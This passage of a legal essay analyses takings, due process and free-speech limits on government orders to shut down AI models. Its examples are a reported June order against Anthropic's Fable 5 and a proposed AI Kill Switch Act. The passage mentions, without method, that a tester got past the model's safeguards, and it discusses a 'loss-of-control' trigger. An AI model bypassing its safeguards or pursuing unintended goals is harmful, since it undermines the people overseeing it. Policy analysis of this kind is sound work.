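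*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) requires the government to compensate the owner when a rule destroys all of a property's economic value. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots when the state banned building on them, and the trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. The hypothetical control leaves 98 percent of the model's value, so *Lucas* does not apply.

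Courts decide most other takings claims with the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably.

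The developer would lose on all three counts. Courts have upheld safety rules that cost owners far more than 2 percent. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking on land whose owner said the ban cut its value from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of 92.5 percent. Developers can hardly say they never expected to need an off switch, since they already build them voluntarily. A rule that makes a company control its own product is ordinary safety regulation.

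Military customers complicate this. The Pentagon litigation showed that Anthropic cannot access a Claude model once it is on military systems. The AI Kill Switch Act has no exemption for military uses, so read literally, it could require a developer to build the access that the Pentagon said it feared. The developer's main problem would then be contradictory demands from two departments, more than any loss of property. Congress could solve that problem with a short exemption.

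### Paying for an order

An order that permanently ends the model's use takes away all of the hypothetical $10 billion. *Lucas* also involved a total loss of value, but the property was land. The Court wrote that owners of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit relied on this passage when it rejected, 2–1, a claim by owners of devices that make rifles fire faster. Maryland had banned the devices but had not taken them for itself.

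A developer can answer that it rents out access to a model instead of selling it, so the model is closer to a building than to goods for sale. No court seems to have ruled on that argument. Even if a court accepted it, the government could still invoke the exception in *Lucas* for uses that the owner never had a right to, such as a nuisance. That exception would fit an order to shut down a model that was breaking into other companies' computers, but it would fit much less well if officials had stopped a model on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

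The government could also argue that the developer still has its other models. Under *Penn Central*, courts consider the owner's property as a whole. If the developer had five models worth $10 billion each, a shutdown order against one would cost it 20 percent of their total value. The developer would reply that it trains, prices and replaces each model separately. A court could reasonably agree to consider the model on its own, since no fixed rule decides what counts as the whole.

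The main precedent for a temporary stop is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). Landowners around Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners studied the lake's pollution, and the Supreme Court held that such a pause is not automatically a taking. It reasoned that land recovers its value when the ban ends. That reasoning does not fit AI models, which lose their value during a pause and don't recover it. The hypothetical model has a commercial life of 24 months, so a 32-month pause would in effect ban it permanently. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much less likely to be a taking, particularly because the developer could still sell the older model and perhaps the new one in the meantime.

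A developer might therefore have a good takings claim if the government stopped a harmless model for a long time. As with trade secrets in *Monsanto*, however, the usual remedy is money, which a developer would normally seek from the US Court of Federal Claims after the shutdown, so the Takings Clause can't keep the model running. It could still make officials more careful, since a mistaken order might cost the Treasury billions. But the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't provide for compensation, and few owners of regulated property have won takings cases.

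The result would be different if the Pentagon seized Claude and ran it under the Defense Production Act. That would be a direct appropriation like the one in *Horne*, so the government would owe payment, whereas it would quite possibly owe nothing for switching the model off.

### Who gets a hearing

Due process does not entitle a company to a hearing about a law that treats everyone alike. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all the property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Supreme Court held that the owners' protection was their power over the officials who made the rule. *Bi-Metallic* covers a duty on every large developer to build a shutdown control, but not an order against one company's model, because that order depends on facts about the model.

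The company must also have an interest that the Constitution protects. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. The definition matters mostly for licensing, since an applicant may have no right to a license it has never held. A developer whose model is already lawfully on sale has a much clearer interest in keeping it there.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) governs how much process is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after filling in a questionnaire and answering the agency's findings in writing. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of more safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing afterward was enough, though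 according to the dissent Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture by then. A company that loses $13.7 million a day can't expect a court to treat its interest as more urgent than Eldridge's.

In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to condemn and destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward if the inspectors were wrong. A better comparison for AI is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which involved a statute that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld this power because the statute set reasonably objective standards for inspectors and gave mine owners a quick way to challenge a closure, including an answer within five days to a request for temporary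 relief.

Review after the fact has to be prompt, though. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him without a hearing first, but ruled for him because the state could have waited until the 15 days were over to decide whether the suspension was justified.

### The June letter as a test

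Anthropic's two models were off for 18 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the government for acting with little warning, behind closed doors and under criteria the public had never seen. The letter reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday evening, leaving little time to prepare.

There was a real risk of a mistake because the two sides disagreed about the facts. As Rozenshtein recounts, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass exposing a few minor weaknesses, which other public models also had. Independent testers could have examined much of this within days, so even a short hearing would have had considerable value under the *Mathews* test.

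The government can answer that Anthropic had some warning and a chance to respond. According to Sacks, it had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The government can also answer that Anthropic could have applied for a license, since the letter formally imposed a license requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But an informal conversation is a poor substitute for written reasons, and Anthropic would have been asking the same department to reconsider. Congress has also exempted these export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

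No judge ruled on any of this. The only known suit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which said it had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that the case ended when access returned. One of the firm's lawyers said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

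Customers have weak constitutional grounds for challenging a shutdown order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), elderly residents wanted a hearing before the government withdrew the funding approval that kept their nursing home open. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, since the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Takings law gives customers no more help. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, ruining a buyer's profitable contract, and the buyer received no compensation. Legion's strongest argument was therefore statutory. According to War on the Rocks, its complaint argued that none of the laws the government might cite authorized the order.

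### The procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu argues that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The bill supplies authority but sets out less of a process.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issuance.

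The five-day limit matches the one in *Hodel*, but the mine owners were entitled to an answer, while a developer could lose without getting one. The bill requires the Secretary to explain the order to Congress but doesn't mention explaining it to the company. It sets no deadline for the court and no date on which an order expires, whereas in *Hodel* an inspector's order ended once the owner had removed the danger. The bill guarantees notice and a chance for a hearing before the government fines a company for disobeying an order, but not before or soon after the shutdown itself. That fine can reach $20 million a day, which is more than the hypothetical model earns, so a company would almost certainly obey and wait.

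A court might uphold this anyway, particularly the D.C. Circuit, which accepted the Pentagon's after-the-fact process in Anthropic's other case in September. But Congress could easily close the likely gaps by requiring written reasons with the order, a decision on every petition, a hearing within a week or two, and an end to the order once the developer shows that it has fixed the problem.

The bill's shutdown triggers also need work. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Some of the bill's triggers are concrete, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally,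 that includes a customer-service bot that starts recommending a competitor. The proportionality requirement would probably stop an official from shutting down a model for that reason, but it is a weak substitute for a clear definition.

The same wording is also too narrow for its sponsors' purposes. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the June letter, but the emergency power would probably not have covered that case. The Commerce Department was worried about what people might do with Fable after bypassing its safeguards, and no harm had been reported. The bill requires an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," which excludes a tester's bypass, and a model that obeys a malicious user isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own.

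### When stopping a model restrains speech

A shutdown control restricts no one until someone uses it. When the government orders a company to use it, millions of people lose a tool they use to write and a source they read, and the developer may claim its own right to free speech.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the nearest precedent. Congress had given TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app, which about 170 million Americans used. If ByteDance did not sell, American companies could no longer distribute or host it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data about American users. Because that purpose was unrelated to what anyone said on the app, the justices applied intermediate scrutiny, and they upheld the law unanimously. The government had also feared that China would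 covertly manipulate what users saw, which is a concern about content, but the Court decided that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

A shutdown order could follow the same reasoning if the model had been stealing passwords or attacking a power grid. The government may not even need to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, and held that the First Amendment didn't apply even though the order stopped book sales. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by contrast, the Court struck down as a prior restraint an order that had closed a newspaper as a nuisance because of its attacks on local officials. An order that stopped a model because of its political answers would be the same kind of restraint.

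The June letter falls between those two cases because the danger lay in the model's answers. When a model's answer contains instructions for breaking into a computer, the government wants to suppress the answer because of its content, and it could not justify doing so by citing a concern about data, as Congress did in *TikTok*. It would have to defend the order under a stricter test and explain why blocking the dangerous answers, or the accounts of users who requested them, would not be enough. A hacked safeguard would be a good explanation if the company could not fix it quickly.

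*TikTok* is also a weaker precedent for orders against American companies. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and relied on China's power over ByteDance. TikTok could have avoided the ban through a sale, which would have left its users' speech intact. A developer subject to an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no comparable option, since the bill doesn't say what would end an order.

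If a court treated the shutdown as a restraint on speech, the procedural gaps would matter much more. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. A petition that can fail because no one answers it, followed by a lawsuit with no deadline for a decision, would not meet those conditions.

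A power to stop models also gives officials influence over developers who have never received an order. The government reportedly had no plans in June to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, Rozenshtein writes, and Defense Secretary Hegseth treated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Anthropic could have cited both facts as evidence of retaliation. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in any federal power to block models. Published criteria would help a court spot favoritism, because a company could point to a competitor whose model met the same criteria but stayed online.
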